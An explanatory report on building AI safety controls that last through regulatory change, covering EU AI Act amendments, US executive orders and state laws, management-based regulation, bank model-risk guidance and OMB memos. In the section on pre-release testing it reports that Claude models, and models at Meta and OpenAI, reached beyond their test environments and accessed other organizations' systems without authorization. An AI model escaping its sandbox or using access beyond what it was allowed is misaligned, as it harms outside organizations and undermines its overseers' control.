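# Designing AI safety controls that survive rapid regulatory change

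## What a control is and how the rules around it have changed

A control is a technical or organizational measure that reduces a risk or shows that someone is managing it. The term comes from auditing and information security, where locked server rooms and second signatures on large payments are controls. Companies that develop AI systems, and deployers that use them, such as banks and hospitals, have similar controls. They test models for dangerous abilities, assess whom a system could harm, limit the personal data that goes into it, label its output and report incidents to an authority. The law requires many of these measures, and it has changed quickly since 2023. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and postponed large parts of it two years later. One US president signed a broad order on AI safety, and the next revoked it less than fifteen months later. Anyone building a control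 therefore has to consider how much of it will still be useful after the next change.

A pre-release model test is a technical control. For example, a company might want to know whether its new language model could help someone break into computer networks. Its staff write tasks that require the dangerous ability, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code that exploits it, and decide in advance what score would lead the company to restrict the model or hold it back. They then run the tasks, often with the model's refusals switched off, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user would later bring out. The company releases the model if it scores below the threshold, and otherwise adds safeguards and tests again, or waits. The test reduces risk only if a high score leads the company to take one of these steps.

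Organizational controls matter as well. An accountable officer is one named person who receives the test results, decides on the release and answers for the decision. Without such a person, a bad score can pass through several teams, each assuming that another will act. The officer needs the authority to stop a release, and there should be a written record of each decision and the evidence for it. Some laws require a post of this kind. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires certain organizations to appoint a data protection officer.

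Six US companies went further in September 2026, though no law required them to. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with four layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists these as controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets it as formalizing self-regulation.

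### How law reaches a control

Statutes are the slowest instrument, at least on paper. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council of national governments must then agree on a text. For the AI Act, that took from 2021 to July 2024, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Amending the act was faster. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported. The duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, would otherwise have begun to apply six days later. Companies had followed the negotiations and could guess the outcome, but the old date remained legally binding until late July.

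The US Congress can override state laws by statute, which is called preemption, and its members have repeatedly tried to do so for AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Developers can learn from these drafts what Congress might do, but not when it might act.

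State legislatures pass and repeal laws faster. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and had repealed it by July 2026. That month, Sequeira (2026) found in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal still singled out the law.

A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature. President Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An order's terms can also change before it is signed. Under Order 14409, of June 2026, developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was ninety days in an earlier draft, according to Defense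 One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

A president can issue an executive order quickly, but it directs federal agencies, and companies feel the effect mainly through what those agencies then do. In Order 14365, of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Simon, Levi and colleagues, in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, point out that the order by itself suspends no state law, and they advise businesses to keep complying. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* bases the same conclusion on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law can preempt state law but an executive order alone cannot. The Attorney General set up the task force on 9 January 2026, and it was slow to sue, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal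 Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Its first court appearance came in April, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado and the department joined the case. The details deserve some caution because the source is Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

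The word "voluntary" in an order needs similar care. Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides that its section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system. A company may have the right to decline to take part and still need the government's goodwill to release a model.

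Regulators' guidance ranks below statutes and orders. It tells companies how an authority interprets the law, and the authority can change it without a parliamentary vote. The European Commission has published guidelines on the practices that the AI Act bans and on what counts as an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists both as aids to applying the rules. Courts may interpret the law differently. In the US, guidance can be secret. An official said in early August 2026 that the testing framework under Order 14409 was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it, so nobody who hadn't received it could design a control to fit it. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models it covers.

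Courts can change the rules without anyone amending the text. A lawsuit may take years, which gives some warning, but the ruling can take effect the day it is issued. In July 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement many companies used to send personal data to the US, with no grace period. Courts can also apply laws that don't mention AI to AI controls. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it accelerated safety testing. The states still have to prove this. Whatever the outcome, such suits make a company's test records possible evidence, including records of tests that no AI statute required.

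Standards are documents in which technical bodies spell out how to meet a goal. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Such standards arrive slowly. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

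Contracts change without any public procedure, when the parties renegotiate or the term runs out. They can therefore keep a control in force after the law behind it has gone. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system on condition that the supplier tests it for bias can insist on the tests even if the legislature drops the requirement. Governments use agreements too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

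### The changes up to December 2026

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's law, SB 53, was an early target of the campaign against state regulation. A leaked draft of Order 14365 mentioned it, but the signed version gave only Colorado's law as an example, as the consultancy ML Strategies observed. SB 53 has outlasted Colorado's law and is still in force. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) cover the two newer state laws, which take effect at the start of 2027.

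| Date | Legal change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply | In force |
| October 2015 and July 2020 | The EU's Court of Justice strikes down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the US | A third arrangement dates from July 2023; the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 and the challenger appealed |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 on AI safety | No longer in force; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
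| 2024 | Colorado passes its AI Act (SB 24-205) | No longer in force; the state had repealed it by July 2026 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act | Applies in part; most rules since 2 August 2026 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 against state AI laws | Invalidates no state law by itself; the Justice Department's task force dates from January 2026 |
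| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration of developers is open |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Testing framework final since August, still unpublished in mid-October |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; yearly independent audits begin in 2028 |
| July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amends the AI Act | In force since 27 July; high-risk duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

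### Three tests for a control

Three questions apply to a control after any of these changes: whether it is still required, whether it is still used, and whether it still reduces harm. The answers often differ, though people tend to treat the answer to one as the answer to all three.

Whether a control is required depends on where the company operates and on every instrument that applies to it there, including contracts, so revoking one order does not settle the question. Evidence that a control is used consists of dated results and decisions that depended on them. A written policy is not enough. Whether a control prevents harm is the hardest of the three questions to judge, because prevented harm leaves no trace, and rules change too often and too many at a time for a clean comparison of before and after.

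In the US, pre-release testing raises three questions with different answers: whether the law requires it, whether companies do it, and whether it reduces harm. Federal law no longer requires developers to report their safety tests, since that duty lapsed with Order 14110, but California requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks. Companies still test. The record on harm is mixed, partly because testing itself led to harm in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization after reaching the internet from the company's test environments. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents are a reason to seal off test environments rather than stop testing, because an untested model might well behave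 the same way in customers' hands. A company that asked only whether testing was required, or whether its staff still did it, would have had no reason to examine those environments.

A control can also be required and used but achieve little. Companies covered by the AI Act must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but Lewis Silkin explains that since the amendment, no specific outcome is required. A firm could keep a full set of attendance sheets while its staff learned very little.

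### Stranded controls and the two layers

A stranded control is one that a company built mainly for a rule that has since been withdrawn, struck down or rewritten, and that serves no other purpose. Colorado's repealed act required a developer that discovered its system was discriminating to notify the state's attorney general within ninety days. A procedure that only produced and sent that notice became stranded after the repeal, unless another rule required the same notice. The bias test that found the discrimination is not stranded. The act no longer requires it, but it still finds unfair decisions, which can lose a company customers and expose it to lawsuits under older laws.

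Most controls have a core that reduces risk under any rule and a rule-specific layer that exists only to satisfy one rule's wording, format or deadline. It helps to separate the two. In the model test, the core includes the tasks, the score that triggers action, the officer's decision and the repairs that follow. The rule-specific layer includes the form in which the company reports the result, the office that receives it, the date and the vocabulary.

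Official terms can change too. On the day the companies signed their accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. A supplier that copies federal terms into its paperwork may have to relabel some forms, but its tests will stay the same. Similarly, the AI Act's postponed deadlines changed many companies' schedules, but Lewis Silkin advised companies to keep preparing because the underlying duties, including risk management and technical documentation, had not changed and take a long time to put in place.

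The line between the layers is not always clear. Order 14409 gives the government thirty days of access, down from ninety in the draft. The length of access is partly a rule-specific detail, since a developer who had planned a release around ninety days could change the schedule. But it also limits how long testers have to find problems, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks. Some of the sixty lost days were paperwork and some were testing time, and a developer can tell which were which only by asking what its own testers would have done with them.

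## Specifications, performance targets and management duties

One control can last much longer than another against the same risk, partly because of how the requirement behind each is worded. Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants and must keep it from discriminating. Lawmakers, or the company's own managers, can write that requirement as a specification, a performance target or a management duty.

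A specification rule sets out exactly what a company must install or do. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, comes close. An employer that hires or promotes with an automated tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, using a formula the city prescribes. The auditor finds the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the share for the group it selects most often. If the tool picks 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum.

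A performance rule sets a result to reach and lets the organization choose how to reach it. US agencies adopted something like this for hiring in 1978. Under their guidelines' rule of thumb, they generally treat it as evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. A company could make 0.8 its own minimum and let its engineers decide how to stay above it.

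A management rule requires an organization to assess its own risks, plan for them and keep records. The EU AI Act mostly takes this approach to high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must look for foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, reduce them, test the system, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. The act doesn't define an acceptable level of bias. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act leaves such details to technical standards. Most of those standards are still missing, so developers and auditors have to turn the general duties into tests themselves.

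### How each form ages

Of the three forms, specifications usually become outdated first as technology changes. The arithmetic in Local Law 144 suits a tool that scores or screens applicants, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that discusses them with a recruiter and words its answers differently each time. US health regulators avoided this problem when they dropped a proposed list of technologies from their data-security rule under HIPAA, the health-privacy law. Specifications can also hold technology back, because a company has little reason to look for a better method when the law already names the one it must use (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003, *Management-Based Regulation*). After a repeal, a specification is also the form most likely to leave a company with a stranded control, because the company built exactly what the text described. The advantage of specifications is that anyone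 can tell whether a company has complied.

A performance target can outlast several generations of technology if the number still tracks the harm. Compute thresholds, which serve as a proxy for a model's danger, become less accurate as developers learn to do more with less computation. A number also gives political opponents something definite to attack. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal outcomes alone, which the 0.8 ratio measures. Applicants can still sue, but employers who monitored the ratio only because of federal investigators no longer have that reason to do so.

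The text of a management rule can stay the same for a long time because companies keep updating the work they do to comply with it. Risk assessments from 2023 and 2026 may cover almost entirely different hazards and still meet the same requirement. Management rules also give opponents less to object to. For example, the requirement that US federal agencies write impact assessments for their own AI systems carried over from Biden's rules to Trump's. Management duties can still be delayed, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk rules, and companies can let compliance become mere paperwork while the text remains in force.

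### Where management rules work

In Coglianese and Lazer's account, a management rule applies while a company is planning, a specification while it is acting, and a performance rule once the results appear. They argue that a government should choose between them by asking how cheaply it can measure the results and how much the regulated companies differ from one another and change over time. If measurement is cheap, a performance target makes sense. If the companies run similar operations with stable technology, the government can find a good method and specify it. If neither holds, the government can still require companies to plan, because they know their own operations better than inspectors do. Coglianese and Starobin (2020), in a later chapter also called *Management-Based Regulation*, argue for management rules on environmental problems that other kinds of rule have handled poorly.

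AI development meets the conditions for management rules fairly well. Two companies may build on the same model and use it for quite different things, and either may replace it within months. The worst harms are rare, so a regulator can't measure them in advance. But as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, the conditions that make it hard to set a target or specify a method also make it hard to judge whether a company has planned well.

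Food safety is an example of regulation through management duties. US inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to go through every stage of production, identify the points where they could remove a hazard, and set and monitor a limit at each. When a reading crossed the limit, the plant had to find the cause, correct it and keep the product off the market. Each plant chose its own limits and procedures, and inspectors could read all the records.

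The early results were mixed. In 2000 and 2001 the department examined 47 plants in depth, fewer than one in a hundred, and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet the department's sampling found about 10 to 60 percent less Salmonella than before the rule, depending on the kind of meat. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons don't rule out other causes. The figures are consistent with a rule that did some good even though many plants carried it out badly.

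A duty to plan can change what a company does even if the company is free to ignore its plan. Coglianese and Lazer explain this with a small model, in which a company plans voluntarily if the gain it expects from acting on the plan, E(M), exceeds the cost of planning, C. If a study has a one-in-ten chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million, E(M) is $100,000, and the company will pay for the study if it costs less than that. If the study costs $150,000, the company won't do it unless a law requires it. But once it has paid, it will act on any profitable finding without further pressure, so in such cases a duty to plan is enough.

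By the same arithmetic, a regulator can discourage planning. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the study will reveal a danger that costs $2 million to fix, and the regulator would force the company to fix it, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the company is better off not doing the study. AI developers face a similar calculation now that test records can become evidence in lawsuits like the one eight states brought against OpenAI. A law that punishes bad test results without requiring the tests gives developers a reason to test less. Coglianese and Lazer think the usual case needs penalties both for failing to plan and for failing to carry out the plan.

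Some US states imposed only a duty to plan. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must study how the chemicals move through their plants and write a plan to use less. A state-authorized planner certifies the plan, but the company needn't follow it (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans.

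The best evidence on such laws comes from Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*. Fourteen states adopted them in the 1990s, so she could use the others as a comparison group. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over several years. Toxic releases fell by more pounds at plants subject to a planning law than at the rest, and those plants were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is stronger evidence than the Salmonella figures because a nationwide trend, such as cleaner technology, would have affected plants in both groups of states.

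Gains like these could fade, since managers tend to find the cheapest savings first. Another problem is that plants report their own releases. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate analysis of pollution-prevention plans, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulator can check them.

All these laws dealt with pollution, where using less of a chemical often saves money. AI safety work pays for itself less reliably. A bank that discovers its lending model is rejecting good customers will gladly fix it, but a developer that finds its most popular model can help with cyberattacks may have to give up revenue to fix the problem. A duty to plan will therefore achieve less on its own for AI than for pollution, at least for the most serious risks.

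Companies also impose management duties on themselves and their suppliers. Coglianese and Nash describe how Ford, with 140 manufacturing sites in 26 countries, required every plant to follow the same management practices instead of imposing uniform pollution equipment or emissions limits. The technology could vary with local conditions. Ford later asked its main suppliers to do the same. A company that deploys one AI system across the EU and several US states could copy this by using the same review process everywhere and adapting only the tests and forms to local law.

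### Rules that schedule their own review

Lawmakers can also plan for a rule to change. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use "planned adaptation" to mean programs in which a regulator commits in advance to revisiting a rule and gathers the evidence it will need to do so. They looked for examples across US environmental, health and safety regulation and found few. A familiar example is the limits on common air pollutants, which the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review against current science every five years. The Act also funds research between reviews.

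Even that agency has often missed its deadline. A review takes staff away from new problems and reopens a dispute the regulator has only just settled. Companies that have paid to comply with the old version may prefer to keep it, especially if it burdens newcomers. Reviews can also pile up quickly, as they did in the food-safety program. Officials in two of the Department of Agriculture's largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years just to read the plans meat plants had already written. Coglianese and Lazer thought plants might keep old plans until the government caught up, or change them and operate for years on plans no official had read.

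The AI Act contains more planned adaptation than most laws. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point to its regular reviews, its reporting duties and its regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can try out systems and get advice from the authority. Each member state has to set up at least one sandbox. The Commission can also update some of the act's annexes without a new law. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because companies and regulators work out what a vague duty means by trying to apply it. If lawmakers fix the details too early, they lose the chance to learn from those attempts. But the uncertainty burdens companies, and the same article cites surveys in which firms put off investment because they couldn't tell what the law required.

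The biggest change to the act so far, the 2026 amendment, came from ordinary politics. It postponed the high-risk duties before they had applied to anyone. Lawmakers were responding to one real problem, the missing standards, but nobody could yet say whether the duties reduce harm. A developer doesn't have to wait for lawmakers' reviews. It can set its own date for replacing a test and collect results that show whether the test still finds problems.

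### Fifteen years of bank guidance

US banks offer a good long-running example of a management duty applied to software. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, meaning the losses and bad decisions that result when a model is wrong or its output is misused. Here, a model is any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula that scores loan applicants.

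The regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document how each one worked and where it was likely to fail. People who hadn't built the model were to validate it by checking whether its theory made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The regulators called the principle behind this "effective challenge", meaning that reviewers needed the knowledge to find faults, the independence to report them, and enough influence to get changes made. The board and senior managers were responsible for the whole system, and internal auditors checked that it worked. Banks had to apply the same scrutiny to models they bought.

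The guidance named no technology and set no level of accuracy, so it still applied when banks began to replace simple scoring formulas with machine learning. A validator could check whether borrowers rated safe by a neural network had repaid their loans, just as with a formula. The guidance was not formally binding, but bank examiners used it, and banks treated it much like a rule. Coglianese and Lazer had warned that this can happen with non-binding guidance in general, and that companies may then lose the flexibility it was meant to give them.

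The OCC revised its guidance in 2026. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026), the new version keeps the main parts of the 2011 scheme, including development, validation, monitoring, governance and third-party products. But it excludes generative and agentic AI. The stated reason is that these technologies are novel and changing rapidly.

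That exclusion suggests that management rules can become outdated too, probably in their scope, where they define what counts as a model. The bank guidance survived the move to machine learning because the output was still an estimate that someone could later compare with the facts. A chatbot that drafts letters to customers makes no prediction to compare. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, report a similar difficulty from studies of AI developers, who struggle to say what a fair output is when a system can produce almost anything.

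The exclusion removes one set of expectations for banks, but financial regulators still apply existing law to AI, as Sarker notes. A chatbot that misleads borrowers can break consumer protection rules whatever the model guidance covers. A bank that already has its chatbot in the inventory and under independent review would have little reason to stop, because the reviewer would still find faults. The bank would only have to replace the parts of its validation procedure that assume a numerical prediction.

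### Compliance on paper

A sceptic could say that management rules last because companies don't campaign against a duty they can meet by writing a document, and politicians have little to gain by repealing it. The history of the Massachusetts law fits this account. Coglianese and Nash describe how industry negotiated a planning duty to avoid bans on many toxic chemicals, which environmental campaigners seemed likely to win. The legislature passed the law unanimously.

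Deng and colleagues use the term symbolic compliance to describe a company setting up the committees, documents and reviews that regulators expect without changing its products or risks. They draw on research about older laws. After the US banned discrimination at work, companies built personnel procedures that courts came to accept as evidence of good conduct, even where little had changed. Later work found a similar pattern in privacy law. Vague duties encourage symbolic compliance because nobody can say exactly what would count as failing to meet them.

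Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and concluded that similar dynamics "may already be emerging". Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking, or said that documentation had become a compliance task. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where older laws already apply, companies often required fairness testing formally without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Some practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to declare a model fair.

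The review also contains contrary evidence. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated staff, routine fairness tests and documentation that counts towards employees' performance targets. Practitioners often got funding for this work by citing regulation, sometimes before it applied. They mostly blamed superficial reviews on a shortage of time and staff, and more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave the work low priority. If reviews are superficial mainly for these reasons, a more precise law would make the paperwork more precise, but the people doing it would still be overworked.

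This evidence is limited because most of the studies rely on interviews, typically with a few dozen people. Only two ran controlled experiments, and few looked at generative AI. Interviews can reveal how people feel about a review process, but not whether it prevented harm. Older research on environmental management systems comes closer to measuring that. Coglianese and Nash report that British facilities with such systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar facilities without them, but had no fewer accidents. Most of the other comparisons they cite found some reduction in pollution.

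Local Law 144 provides a more direct test. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required disclosures from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no disclosures ignored the law or wasn't covered by it.

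Nearly all the published audits also reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a worse ratio had an incentive to conclude that its tool fell outside the law, so the published audits may be unrepresentative.

These results weaken the simple version of the sceptic's argument, because Local Law 144 is a specific rule, not a vague management duty. It states the calculation, how often the audit must happen and who must do it. Its scope is vague, though, and that was enough to leave the public with almost nothing to read. Companies can comply on paper with any form of rule if they decide for themselves whether it applies, or if nobody checks.

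### Adding a measured outcome

The usual remedy is to attach a measured result to the management duty. Alongside its planning rule for meat plants, the Department of Agriculture tested products for Salmonella and E. coli and set limits for both, so a plant with perfect paperwork would still fail if its beef was contaminated. The tests couldn't have replaced the plans, because they covered few samples and meat sometimes had to leave the plant before the results were ready.

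In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the company Supreme Beef, that the department had exceeded its authority with the Salmonella limit, partly because the limit measured bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant. The duty to plan was not at issue and continued. A measured outcome can therefore be the first part of a rule to be struck down, and a company that tracks it only because the government does will then stop tracking it. The case also suggests that a lasting measure should reflect something the organization controls. An AI developer can be responsible for how often its own model helps testers posing as fraudsters, but not for the national rate of online fraud.

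A performance target also needs a test that is hard to cheat. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) examines this problem in diesel engines. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The cars met a clear target in the test, but on the road some released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI developers can produce misleading scores without intending to cheat, for example by training a model on questions that resemble the test. It helps to keep some test questions secret, change them often, and compare the scores with what happens after release.

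Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified, rather than ask for longer reports. A record of a delayed release or a withdrawn feature is harder to produce just for appearances than a set of completed templates. It doesn't prove that the decision was right, so measured results are still necessary.

An organization writing its own controls can choose the form separately for each part of a problem, as Coglianese and Lazer suggest for regulators. If a harm shows up quickly and an outsider can count it, the organization can set a target and let the engineers decide how to meet it. If every team does the same job in the same way and will for years, it can specify the step, such as keeping logs or cutting test environments off from the internet. Most other AI risks call for a management duty, with a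 named person responsible, at least one result that the organization controls and an outsider can check, and a date for replacing that measure. For the hiring tool, that would mean a yearly review of how recruiters actually use it, impact ratios calculated by someone outside the hiring team, and a written reason whenever the company keeps a tool that scores below 0.8.

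## Testing, safety frameworks and oversight roles under changing US policy

Federal agencies use AI to help read breast exams, sort tips for investigators and identify people from photographs. The White House rules for these uses resemble the bank guidance on models. Agencies must list their systems, test the risky ones, get an independent review of the results and monitor the systems afterwards. In 2025 a Republican administration that had set out to remove barriers to AI inherited the rules from a Democratic one. Frontier developers kept up similar controls through the same change of president, at first with no law requiring them.

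### Two memos for federal agencies

On 28 March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management, issued memo M-24-10, under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, to carry out part of Biden's Order 14110. The memo stayed in force when Trump revoked the order. Three days later, he signed a new order requiring OMB to revise the memo, and on 3 April 2025 OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

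| Control | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Appoint within 60 days; at least grade GS-15 in smaller agencies | Keep or appoint within 60 days; at least GS-14 in smaller agencies |
| Governance board (large agencies) | Deputy head in the chair; at least two meetings a year | Deputy head in the chair; no minimum number of meetings |
| Inventory of AI uses | Yearly and public, plus totals for most uses left off the list | Yearly and public; no duty to give totals for the rest |
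| Testing before use | In conditions close to real use; no use unless tests show the benefits and adequate control of the risks | Tests and a plan to reduce risks, both reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks, people affected and data; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Adds costs, a reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk; no explicit weighing rule |
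| Monitoring | Continuous; human review and new tests at least once a year | Continuous; periodic tests and human review "where feasible" |
| Human intervention | Identify decisions the AI may not take alone; fail-safe if nobody can step in at once | Oversight "suitable" to the use; fail-safe when practicable |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may waive a practice that would raise overall risk or block critical operations | Same test, same officer |
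| Deadline for risk practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 365 days, so 3 April 2026; pilots exempt |

Every control in the table appears in both memos. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) calls the continuity more striking than the change and predicts that agencies' spending on AI experts, oversight and inventories will keep its value. Some of these controls also had support outside the memo. Trump's 2020 order started the inventories, and Congress made them a statutory duty in 2022. Another statute requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A new administration could change what these documents contain but would need Congress to eliminate them.

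The table also shows how much a control's strength can change while its name stays the same. An agency could satisfy the 2025 version of almost every row with less work than the 2024 version took. The impact assessment is a partial exception. In 2024 an assessment could end without anyone being responsible for its finding, but now one person has to sign it and take responsibility. However, the new memo also tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, where a junior manager may find it hard to refuse.

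### What changed underneath

The largest change is in which systems the rules cover. The 2025 memo merged the 2024 memo's two categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, into "high-impact" AI. Both memos cover systems whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision. But the 2024 memo also listed particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and presumed that a system was covered if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. The 2025 memo's list applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision. If software ranks incoming threats and an agent reads the top twenty, the ranking influences which threats the agent sees, but an official can still argue that the agent's own reading is the basis for any decision.

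The list became shorter. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* noted that it no longer includes election security or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Emotion detection is also gone. Any of these uses still counts if it meets the general definition, but it is no longer presumed to.

Agencies can also remove a listed use from the rules more easily now. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could do that, based on a written risk assessment of the particular system, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and send the officer written documentation. The officer may overrule the decision, and the agency still has to publish a summary.

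OMB dropped most of the duties owed directly to the people affected, including assessing a system's effects on equity, notifying people it has harmed, and letting people opt out in favour of a human (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*). Agencies must still offer human review and appeals where appropriate. Because of the merger, the appeals duty now extends to safety systems, which it did not cover under the 2024 memo. But people who don't know that software helped reject their claim have no reason to question the software, so an agency can meet the requirement and still receive very few appeals.

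An agency that built tests for disparities between demographic groups can keep using them. The new impact assessment must still cover potential effects on civil rights, and monitoring must still look for results that may break civil rights law. A test that compares error rates across groups provides evidence for both. Little becomes obsolete, mainly the old category labels and the form fields that recorded them.

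The new memo words the test for waivers the same way as the 2024 memo, although Langevin (2026) writes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the test became broader and more permissive. The 2024 memo already required public disclosure of waivers, which Brookings presented as new. The new memo does loosen the rules by narrowing the presumption and adding an exemption for pilot programs. A pilot can skip the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the practices where it can. Participants must be able to opt in and out when possible. Under the 2024 memo, a pilot was a way to finish testing, with strong safeguards in place.

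The old deadline of December 2024 was never fully enforced either. OMB gave 206 AI uses an extra year to comply, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, a blog post by BABL AI, which sells AI audits. All other covered systems were supposed to comply or stop by the deadline. Four months later, the new memo gave everyone another year.

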